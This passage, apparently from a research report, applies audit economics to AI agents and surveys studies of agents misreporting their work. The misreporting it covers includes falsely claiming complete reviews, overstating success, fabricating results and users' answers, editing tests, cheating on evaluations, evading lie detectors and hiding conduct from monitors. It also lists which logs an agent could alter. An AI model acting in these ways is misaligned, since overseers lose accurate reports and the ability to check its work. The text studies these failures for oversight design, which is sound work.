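That is probably too strong, because Seva Mandir had discretion too. It credited teachers for days when a camera malfunctioned, much as the nurses' scheme excused days when a machine did. But a teacher had to report the fault within 48 hours, and Seva Mandir then sent someone to replace the camera. Seva Mandir wanted its schools open, whereas the health officials had not asked for the nurses' scheme. It came from the head of the district, but the health officials had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Granting exemptions let them placate the nurses without openly defying the district head.

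The comparison between teachers and nurses is not itself an experiment, and the two groups differed in other ways. Teachers gained or lost money with almost every day's attendance, while nurses faced a penalty only if they missed more than half of the monitored days. Job security is a less convincing explanation, because the newer nurses had yearly contracts, as many village teachers do, and their attendance also fell back.

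The nurses' scheme also had back-checks. Surprise visits exposed the decline in attendance, while absence would have looked stable from the official figures alone. But a back-check can only correct a record if someone with authority acts on it. The district's chief medical officer was already receiving graphs from Seva Mandir that showed the exempt days increasing.

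## When does an audit make honest reporting the better choice?

A nurse in Udaipur could miss most of the monitored days and keep full pay, as long as a supervisor accepted the excuses. For a nurse who cared only about pay and free time, staying at home was the better choice. Similarly, auditing records deters an agent from making false entries only if the agent loses more from them, on average, than it gains.

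### The audit inequality

Suppose a false record is worth G more to the agent than an honest one. The principal audits the record with probability p, and an audit exposes a false record with probability d. An exposed agent loses G and also incurs a penalty L, such as a fine or the loss of a job.

The chance of exposure is p multiplied by d, or pd. The agent keeps G with probability 1 − pd and pays L with probability pd, so the average payoff from falsifying is

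(1 − pd)G − pdL

Honest reporting has a payoff of zero on this scale. It is at least as good as falsifying when the expression above is zero or less, which means

pd ≥ G/(G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 4, pd must reach 0.2. If audits expose half of the false records they examine (d = 0.5), the principal has to audit 40% of records (p = 0.4).

If the auditor reads only documents that the agent also controls, and d drops to 0.1, the principal would need p = 2, which is impossible. Even auditing every record would deter the agent only if L rose to at least 9, because 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

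| Chance that an audit exposes a false record (d) | Share of records to audit if L = 4 | Smallest L that deters if every record is audited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 3 |
| 0.1 | No share is enough | 9 |

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) proves a more general version for people such as loan applicants, who can either improve their qualifications or fake them. In one example, real improvement costs an applicant 0.6 and inflating a self-reported asset figure costs 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. An applicant who is exposed loses 2, the loan worth 1 plus a penalty of 1. Faking therefore has no advantage once the lender exposes at least one fake in five.

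### Better evidence or more audits

Doubling p or d has the same effect on the inequality, so a principal whose audits already work fairly well can improve whichever is easier. The formal argument for independent evidence is that p can't go above 1, so raising p isn't enough if d is below G/(G + L). The principal then has to improve the evidence, raise the penalty or reduce what the agent gains.

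Several weak audits can add up to a strong one if their chances of success are independent. Three auditors who each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a false record would together have about a 27% chance, which is more than the 20% required. But an auditor who misses an invented dialysis session because the doctor forged the chart will miss it again on a second reading, and so will a colleague who reads the same chart. Ten readings might therefore leave the chance of exposure, d, at 0.1, while one check of a log kept by another department could raise it much more.

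Agents can also lower d. *Hardball and the soft touch*, a study of insurance contracts, considers policyholders who take evasive steps that make their claims more expensive to verify. An auditor may also suspect a false entry without being able to prove it, as happened when a German lung centre's original files disappeared. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) treats the evidence that could prove a breach as something the principal has to design along with the contract. A hospital, for example, could send a copy of each laboratory result to an outside body before anyone disputes it.

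In the model in Kessler's *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (2004), the frequency of audits makes no difference if the auditor is honest, or if a corrupt auditor can hide evidence but not forge it. Frequency matters alongside accuracy only when someone can forge the evidence. That exception matters a good deal for self-written records, so the model is a stronger argument for putting accuracy first than for auditing rarely.

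### Which reports to check

Audits cost money, and the principal may not need to check every kind of report. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies an investor who can learn a firm's true results only through an audit that the firm pays for. If the contract must specify in advance exactly which reports trigger an audit, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed sum when it does well, and the investor audits only when the firm reports that it can't pay that sum.

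This works because the fixed payment removes any reason to lie about good results. A firm that owes 100 and has made 150 gains nothing by reporting 120. It would gain by claiming that it can't pay, so the investor verifies that claim. Townsend also showed that auditing such claims at random can be better than auditing all of them, because the threat of an audit is enough to keep the firm honest. But Townsend assumed that an audit always reveals the truth (d = 1). Later work often keeps that assumption, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem for its results.

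A transplant inspector could apply the same idea by concentrating on claims of dialysis. This depends on knowing which way an agent would want to lie, and the Houston allegations suggest that isn't always predictable.

An audit can also backfire if the agent can avoid it by saying less. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that must report how strongly each part of a question influenced its answer. An auditor tests some of these statements by changing that part of the question a few times and seeing whether the answer changes. With so few trials the test is noisy, so even an accurate statement loses some points on average. If the auditor mostly tests the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid the loss by calling nothing important.

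Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the highest-scoring report. Under this audit rule, it reported 37% of the factors as having no influence when they did have some. When the auditor reserved 10% of the same budget for tests that didn't depend on the report, about 98% of its reporting was truthful.

Townsend's investor audits a claim that the firm would like to make even when it is false. Zhang and colleagues' auditor tests admissions, which gives the model a reason not to make any. A developer who investigates only the problems that a coding agent reports gives the agent the same reason not to report them. Using some of that time to check work that the report doesn't mention would reduce the advantage of leaving problems out.

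### Making falsification less worthwhile

The principal can also change the stakes. Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, contrasts models in which the insurer pays to verify a claim with models in which the policyholder pays to build a false one. If falsifying costs the agent F, whether or not an audit follows, the condition becomes

pd ≥ (G − F)/(G + L)

With G = 1, L = 4 and F = 0.5, pd only needs to reach 0.1. The weak audit from the earlier example would now be enough, provided the principal audited every record.

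Lacker and Weinberg (1989) studied contracts for sharing risk when falsification is possible but costly. They worked out the best contract that leaves no reason to falsify, and found that a contract that allows some falsification can do better (as described in Perez-Richet and Skreta 2022, *Test Design under Falsification*). An insurance example shows why. If inflating a claim by a dollar costs the policyholder 30 cents, an insurer can remove the temptation by paying less than 30 cents for each extra dollar claimed, but an honest policyholder with a large loss would then receive very little. Likewise, making dialysis worth fewer points on the liver list would reduce the gain from inventing it, but would also lower the priority of patients whose kidneys have really failed.

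Perez-Richet and Skreta ask how to design a test when the agent can falsify what goes into it. Their main example is a car whose software recognises an emissions test and cuts emissions while the test runs. Suppose the legal limit is 100 units, approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and each unit of faked reduction costs 0.1. The regulator sets the pass mark at 90. Faking a car's emissions down from 105 to 90 would cost 1.5, more than approval is worth. Faking them down from 95 would cost only 0.5, so the manufacturer would do it, but that car was legal anyway. The test therefore approves the legal cars and rejects the illegal ones, although some legal cars pass by cheating.

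If faking is cheaper and the pass mark is already as strict as it can be, the best test in this model approves some failing cars at random. If approval is worth 1 to a manufacturer and faking costs 0.7, the manufacturer does equally well by reporting a failing result honestly and having a 30% chance of approval. A regulator would have trouble defending that policy in public, and would need to know the cost of faking to set the odds.

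The result for costless falsification is more useful for AI agents. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that in this case, the receiver can learn something from a test only if the test can also detect falsification. Writing "all tests pass" takes a coding agent almost no effort, whether or not the tests passed, so a stricter standard for the closing report would achieve little without a way to check the report.

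Another option is to reduce G. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a reason to do so even when nobody lies. It considers agents who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. If a school pays teachers for test scores, for instance, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing. One teacher in South Carolina went further and gave pupils answers to questions on a statewide test.

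Their model of a home builder takes this to an extreme. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how careful it is, and a house built without any care is worth nothing. The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. If the owner pays a bonus for speed, the builder puts all of that effort into speed. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

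A fixed wage also removes the financial gain from reporting a false completion date, so the principal has less need for audits. But the principal gives up the power to reward good work, and some decisions require a measure, such as how Eurotransplant ranks patients. An audit of the records also can't catch an agent who shifts effort towards the measure without lying, as with the balloon pumps for heart patients.

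### When the agent can buy the auditor

An auditor may see the falsification and keep quiet. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, models a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor inspects a sample of the agent's products for faults, while the principal sees only that the products have arrived. If the supervisor and agent can't make secret deals, the principal can pay the supervisor a flat wage and expect honest reports, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. If they can make such deals, they will agree to report few faults and share the benefit. In this example, the supervisor is then useless, and the principal would do better not to hire one.

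In the numerical example above, an agent caught by the auditor stands to lose 5 (the gain of 1 and the penalty of 4), so it would pay a bribe of up to 5 for the auditor's silence. To make refusing the bribe worthwhile, the principal would have to pay the auditor at least 5 for each exposed falsification. Raising the penalty L to 9 would raise that minimum payment to 10, so a harsher penalty also makes it more expensive to keep the auditor honest. *Frequent Audits and Honest Audits* (Bizzotto and De Chiara, 2022) finds a similar drawback to more frequent audits, which require larger payments to the auditor in its model.

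An agent can also pay a supervisor not to look at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying for a false result. In the inequality, paying the supervisor not to look lowers p, and paying for a false result lowers d.

Large rewards for exposing falsification would tempt auditors to invent it. Tirole's model suggests that it is better to tie the supervisor's pay to some other observable sign of true quality. The bonus in Gujarat did this by rewarding readings close to the back-checks, whether those readings were good or bad for the factory. Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier, but auditors in Gujarat filed false readings even though the state already limited how long a firm could audit the same factory.

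### Where the calculation breaks down

The inequality assumes that an agent loses its gain when it is caught. In transplant medicine it usually doesn't, because auditors arrive long after the operation and the patient keeps the liver. If the agent keeps its gain, the condition becomes pd ≥ G/L. With the same numbers, pd must reach 0.25 instead of 0.2. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no audit can deter the agent.

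The penalty also has to be likely. If authorities impose a penalty of 4 in only a quarter of the cases that auditors expose, an agent who weighs the odds will treat it as a penalty of 1. Even if exposure also takes away the gain, pd must then reach 0.5. German surgeons who saw the prosecutions collapse had some reason to discount the penalty this way, although a trial or time in custody is itself a penalty.

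In theory, a very large penalty can make up for rare audits. At Hannover, inspectors examined 21 of 234 liver transplants, so the probability of an audit, p, was about 0.09. Even if inspectors caught every false report in the cases they examined, the penalty would have had to be about ten times the gain to deter misreporting, assuming exposure also cancelled the gain. Townsend notes that if punishment could be harsh enough, the audit rate could be almost zero. But Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cap the penalty in their model because the law or an agent's limited means usually caps it in practice.

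Auditors can also penalize honest agents by mistake. In the earlier case where the principal audits every record and d = 0.1, if the auditor also wrongly accuses 5% of honest agents, an honest agent loses 0.05 × L on average, and the penalty needed for deterrence doubles from 9 to 18. If the auditor wrongly accuses 10%, no penalty deters dishonesty, because honest and dishonest agents are equally likely to be penalized. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations tends to prefer severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers the opposite.

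Agents must know, or at least believe, that an audit is likely enough to make honesty the better choice. Olken told the Indonesian village teams in advance that an audit was certain, and they changed their behaviour before any auditor arrived. A secret audit can still catch a false record, but it deters only agents who suspect one. People may also respond in ways that the arithmetic doesn't predict. In an online experiment reported in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (Henderson, 2024), small rewards for honesty had no effect or made matters worse.

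The gain from falsifying, G, also varies, and the principal often can't observe it. For a surgeon who expects a patient to die without a transplant, G may be far larger than any financial gain. If G is 6 and L is 4, pd must reach 0.6. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when agents differ in what they would lose by being caught, the best uniform audit deters some and leaves the rest undeterred. A well-designed audit can therefore leave some falsification, which still harms the patients who lose their places.

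Finally, the calculation covers only one false record. Suppose pd is exactly 0.2, so that a single false entry brings no advantage, but a doctor makes ten. The audit has a separate 20% chance of exposing each entry, and the doctor keeps the gains from those it misses, which total 8 on average. If the penalty is dismissal, the doctor can suffer it only once. The probability of that is 89%, so the average loss is about 3.6, and the ten false entries bring a net gain of about 4.4. To prevent this, the principal could cancel the gains from every false entry once one is found, which means going back through the agent's earlier records.

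### Careless records

The threat of an audit can deter agents who weigh lying against telling the truth, but not someone who types the wrong blood value without noticing. Such a mistake may even hurt the person who made it, as when Münster's lung programme understated how much oxygen a patient needed.

Agents choose how carefully to check their work, but audits designed to deter lying may affect that choice very little. Suppose unchecked entries are wrong 5% of the time, the chance of catching a wrong entry (pd) is 0.2, and the penalty for an error is 4. Skipping the check then adds an expected penalty of only 0.05 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.04. If the effort of checking outweighs that penalty, the agent will skip it, even though the same audit is strong enough to deter a deliberate lie that would gain the agent 1.

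Punishing every error more severely would encourage care, but it would also give people a reason to hide the mistakes they discover. It is usually better to prevent errors, for example by sending laboratory values to the database automatically, or to have someone else repeat the measurement. Even when audits deter no one, they are still useful because they find mistakes that somebody can correct.

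### Rewards for an AI agent

A coding agent has no salary or medical licence to lose, so the closest equivalent of G and L while a developer is training its model is the reward, a score that the training process uses to make some behaviour more likely. Suppose the developer's grading system gives 1 for a false report of success that it accepts, −4 for one that it detects and 0 for an honest report of failure. Honest reports then score at least as well on average as false ones if the system detects at least a fifth of the false ones.

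Whether the model learns to be honest also depends on the training method. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes models trained with an imperfect lie detector. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, models gave deceptive answers to the great majority of questions if the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. They lied much less with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The 70% figure is specific to this experiment. The trained models were also very likely to evade the detector used in their training, so a developer can't assume that d will stay constant during training.

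Once training ends, the reward no longer applies. A developer who catches a false report can reject the work, but this doesn't change the model unless someone later trains it on the episode. How the agent reports depends on what it learned earlier and on its current instructions.

Those instructions can mention penalties. Zhang and colleagues gave five language models a choice of reports, with the expected payoff written beside each one. The models nearly always chose the report with the highest payoff, whether that meant suppression or the truth. When they had to work out the payoffs themselves from a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. The first result is weak evidence that a threat of audits would keep a working agent honest, because the models only had to pick the largest number from a list.

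For a deployed agent, p and d matter mainly because they determine how many false reports the developer catches before relying on them. The company that sells the agent, however, can lose customers, so audits that customers can read may give it a reason to train the next model differently.

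## How often do AI agents misreport their own work?

Published rates of agents misreporting their own work range from under 1% to over 90%. Models differ, but much of the spread comes from what researchers count as a misreport and which runs they divide by. Some divide by all of an agent's runs and others only by runs that left the work unfinished, so an average of the published rates would be meaningless.

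### Files the agent never opened

Smyth and colleagues asked 12 recent models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or 240 files of mathematical proofs, and write a one-page brief. They also asked each model to state how it had scoped its review.

To determine which files an agent had opened, the researchers looked for lines of text that occurred in only one file. If one of these lines appeared in a tool's output, they counted that file as opened, even if the agent had skipped the rest of it. A judge model then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unopened files.

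In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those 774 runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading, for a total of 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 35.9% of all 1,140 runs.

The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Models also misled in different ways. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, so a test that counted only false statements would have ranked it as the most honest. However, it did not mention the gap in 65.9% of its incomplete reviews.

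The misleading reports often hid real failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, including a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted skipping files missed 77%, but their readers knew that somebody needed to look further.

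These figures do not measure how often agents misreport ordinary work. They come from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse than its rivals.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring the rate in everyday use. They randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents working on public software projects. They took one report from each session and compared its claims with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

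An unsupported claim may still be true, as when an agent writes "the fix works" without running anything and the fix does work. But the researchers left claims unresolved when the records were incomplete, so they may have missed some false ones. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, and sessions they abandoned may never have reached the collection.

Yang and colleagues used a different sample to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. It contained 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

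| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported "All changes are in place" after updating one form, but the page's separate add and edit controls still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without having isolated it as the cause |
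| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent said a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong in two categories. The 69.3% is a share of claims already known to be bad, so it doesn't measure how likely a given report is to overstate success. The share among all bad claims may be lower, because a user soon notices when a feature reported as working doesn't work, but may never question a wrong explanation of why it broke.

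Agents overstated success in several ways. In 110 claims, part of the required work was missing. In 71, the software failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked.

In one of these cases, a user reported that a program could not find certain tables in its database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. Anyone who compared the report with the changed code would have found the new calls, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user objected. The routine discarded every block of database instructions that began with a comment, and every block began with one, so it had run without creating anything.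 The agent would have seen the errors if it had restarted the server before writing its report.

Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the developer and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. A tenth of cases took more than half an hour. These figures exclude the time the developer spent reading and thinking between messages, so the total time was longer.

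*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger set of 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes it found, according to Smyth and colleagues. That figure is a share of episodes, not of sessions. Tang and colleagues identified reporting problems from developers' corrections and complaints, so they missed any false report that the developer believed. They also found that the share of inaccurate self-reporting had grown over time.

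Severe cases are much rarer. A judge model found severe misrepresentation of success in 1.8% of 8,600 coding sessions drawn from SWE-chat and a research group's own work. A session qualified only if the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as untested code being deployed. In one session, a broken tool returned empty answers to all sixteen questions the agent asked its user. The agent made up the user's answers and saved them in a file of decisions for other agents to follow.

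The 1.8% and 37.24% figures are compatible. A report with one unsupported claim about a minor feature counts towards the higher figure but not the lower one. The method behind the lower figure was also designed with particular care to avoid false alarms, and a second model argued against each severe finding.

### Papers by research agents

Agents that run experiments and write papers about them have more to misreport than coding agents, because a single paper may contain hundreds of numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the results of a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. A judge model checked the resulting 135 papers for integrity and passed 21.

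Most failures involved a mismatch between the paper and the work. The method description did not match the code in 52% of the checks on that point, and reported numbers could not be traced to results in 38%. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. The judge rarely found overt cheating, such as results written directly into the code (1%).

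The count of 21 depends heavily on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many. Only three of the nine agents produced any of the 21 papers that passed, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 11 of them.

The researchers then checked 211 reported results by hand and found that 53 had no proper support in the agent's files. Of those 53 numbers, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, statistic or run. In one paper, for example, the "error" of a proposed method was the standard deviation from another experiment. The other six numbers did not appear in the files at all. The sample deliberately included many well-supported numbers, so 53 in 211 is not the rate of unsupported numbers in such papers. After adjustment for the sampling, about 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

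Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is a bigger problem than invention. They are probably right, but their own tests show that an invented number can look like a misattributed one. When they altered reported numbers slightly, so that the new values were certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files. Files full of results contain almost any plausible number, so a figure the agent invented would often appear to have been copied from the wrong place. For example, one paper's figure of 1.57 for the overhead of a quantum circuit matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds, which looks more like coincidence than a copying error.

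Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, coding agents gave fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of the cases its creators inspected. This does not contradict Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own finding that overt cheating was rare, because "invalidated" covers more than invented results.

An agent can also overstate a result without reporting any false numbers. In InnovationEval, a test that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. After the evaluator corrected for selection beyond what the task's rules allowed, little of the claimed improvement remained.

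### Agents that report to a superior

Failures in real sessions are unpredictable, so those sessions don't show how an agent behaves when a task is certain to fail. Guo and colleagues arranged failures in 200 tasks and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives averages across those models.

| Obstacle | Agent did not disclose the problem | Agent passed off an invented file as the real one |
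|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% | – |
| The file lacks the information needed | 76.4% | – |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% (used the other file without saying so) | – |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% | 22.3% |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 45.0% |

The researchers judged invented files generously, counting the agent as honest if it gave any hint, in its reply or in the file itself, that the contents were made up. GPT-5 often wrote such files but always labelled them as synthetic, so it scored zero for both concealment and fabrication when the file didn't exist. But it failed to disclose a broken reading tool 62.5% of the time, so its honesty about missing files evidently did not carry over to broken tools.

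In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a fictional start-up while a second model, acting as its supervisor, gave feedback and decided when each task was done. An auditor model then read the whole history and flagged deceptive exchanges. Over 20 runs per model, the average share of flagged exchanges ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the deception was false information, while concealment and vague answers were less common.

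The auditor found 7.1% more cases when it could read the whole history than when it judged each step separately. Some of the additional cases were omissions several turns after the event that prompted them. In one run, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its documents properly. The model replied that it had "internalized the requirements" but kept citing them incorrectly.

Both experiments show developers what might happen after something goes wrong, but neither measures how often things go wrong. The models are also one or two generations old. And in a simulated consulting project, an auditor may have trouble telling whether a market estimate is deceptive or the model is playing along with a fictional company. This problem doesn't arise when the auditor only has to check whether a file exists.

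### Edited tests and gamed graders

Evaluators usually count evidence tampering, such as editing a test, as cheating, a category that also includes looking up answers and writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched logs from its past evaluations of 2024 and 2025 models for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports the share of logs in which an agent succeeded by cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, agents disabled checks in the code to pass in 0.2% of logs and consulted later versions of the software in 0.1%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they found answers online in 0.3%. The highest figure was 4.8%, on a test of exploiting known security flaws, where agents knocked out the target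 server without using the intended flaw. These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases.

The figures also leave out failed attempts, which were much more common. Each of the five models CAISI examined on SWE-bench Verified edited the test files in at least one task. This is evidence tampering in the strict sense, but it never worked because the scoring program restored the original tests before grading.

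Newer models cheat more often on at least some tests. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran hacking challenges with explicit limits and counted any prohibited or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, whether or not it succeeded. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs per model. These rates are higher than CAISI's partly because CAISI counted only cheating that worked.

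The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. A principal who saw only which tests passed would therefore have overestimated the model's time horizon more than twentyfold.

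OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication, which makes METR less independent than an auditor should be. But they approved it even though the finding was unflattering. OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own safety documentation for the model, according to R&D World.

A model's ranking on one test may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol set the record for cheating on METR's tasks, but on AISI's challenges it cheated slightly less often than the older GPT-5.4.

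Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for these tests. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some accurately described what they had done but considered it allowed, possibly because they misunderstood the rules.

### Why agents misreport

An agent could make the same false claim because it lost track of its work, checked it badly, learned in training that reporting success earns rewards, or meant to mislead. These causes would produce different patterns of false claims, and the evidence fits some better than others.

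An agent that has lost track of which files it opened might report by mistake that it opened them all. To reduce this risk, Smyth and colleagues chose collections that fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The largest collection filled 76% of the smallest window, and the others filled 27% or less. Running out of room therefore can't explain the skipped files, although a model may still overlook text within its window.

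The research papers provide another test of whether agents lose track as their logs grow. Papers that failed the integrity check came from much longer runs, with a median of 9.2 hours compared with 2.3 hours for those that passed. If longer logs were the cause, any given agent should have done worse on its longer runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no such pattern after controlling for the agent and the problem it worked on. Some agents ran longer and also reported less accurately.

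Missing information probably does matter when an agent delegates. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required half of 1,200 runs to use subagents, which are further copies of a model that do part of the work and report back. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The main agent may have known what its subagents had read only from their reports. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Even so, delegation reduced misleading reviews overall, from about 46% of runs to about 30%, because many more reviews were complete.

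Weak checking explains many of the overclaims in real coding work. The agent with the database routine made a real change and assumed that it had the intended effect. Smyth and colleagues found something similar when they gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly and then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected to see. But poor checking can't explain a claim to have read a file that the agent never opened, because the agent only needed to consult its own record of tool calls to know that it hadn't read it.

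Smyth and colleagues found that, within both the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead once they had left files unread. If incompetence were the main cause, the stronger models should have misled less often.

That leaves training as the most plausible general cause. Developers train agents partly by rewarding results that a grader judges successful. If the grader receives only the final report, an agent that reports skipping 40 files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict the output of software tools began adding assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from a judge model without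 making the predictions more accurate.

Training could also produce overclaiming without rewarding a false report. If the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did what it reported, nothing would have taught it to distinguish finishing the work from reporting that it was finished. The difference would appear only later, on tasks long or tedious enough that the agent might stop early. A developer could tell these accounts apart by searching its training logs for false reports that earned high scores. Outsiders don't have those logs, and Smyth and colleagues did not test either account directly.

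Task wording also affects how often agents disclose failures. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three models, the share of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. An agent that may reply only with "A", "B", "C" or "D" can't report that it couldn't open the file. Some of the measured deception is therefore obedience to a badly designed instruction, though the failures that stayed undisclosed without the format are harder to excuse.

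Strategic deception requires an attempt to make the reader believe something false, not just a false statement that the agent had the means to correct. In Guo and colleagues' logs, an agent recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose. In InnovationEval, the agents' transcripts show that they knew they were selecting their best results. Both cases count as falsification, whatever the motive, but neither shows that the agents were trying to mislead the reader rather than produce the kind of answer the task called for.

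The effect of pressure on deception is weak evidence that agents deceive strategically. In the simulated consulting project, Xu and colleagues varied how much was at stake, for example by having the agent lose either some or all of its survey data. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o deceived more as the pressure rose from low to high. But at the most extreme level, where a calculating agent should have had the most reason to lie, GPT-4o became less deceptive and its replies put more emphasis on reliability.

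Smyth and colleagues report that agents have occasionally tried to conceal their conduct from monitors. They also report that after one incident in 2026, METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The falsified calls are hard to explain by carelessness, but a single incident can't show how much everyday overclaiming is strategic. A better test would give an agent the same task twice, once when it expects somebody to compare its report with the logs and once when it doesn't. An agent that had merely lost track or checked its work badly should make about as many false claims either way, unless the prospect of an audit made it more careful. To separate care from strategy, researchers would also have to measure whether the work improved or only the report.

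## Which records can be kept out of an AI agent's control?

Smyth and colleagues used each agent's tool-call log, which the agent had not written, to find that agents had claimed to read files they never opened. A developer who wants the same protection has to know which of a task's records the agent could have written or altered.

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more, but its software charges €4.95 for delivery on an order of exactly €50. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent makes notes on its plan, corrects the comparison in the code, adds a test and runs the tests. It saves the change in the version history, which keeps every saved version of the code, then uploads the change to a shared server with a summary. The developer then merges the change into the product.

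| Record | Who writes it | Can the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and closing summary | The agent | Yes |
| Test files and expected results | Developers and the agent | Yes, unless they are read-only |
| Test output | The test program | It can choose the tests, filter the output or change the program's settings |
| Tool-call log | The harness | Yes, if the log is an ordinary file on the machine where the agent works |
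| Version history on the agent's machine | Version-control software, on the agent's instructions | Yes, including earlier versions |
| Version history on the shared server | The server, from what the agent uploads | It can add versions, but can't change old ones if the server forbids it |
| Copies of the messages to and from the model | The company that runs the model | No |

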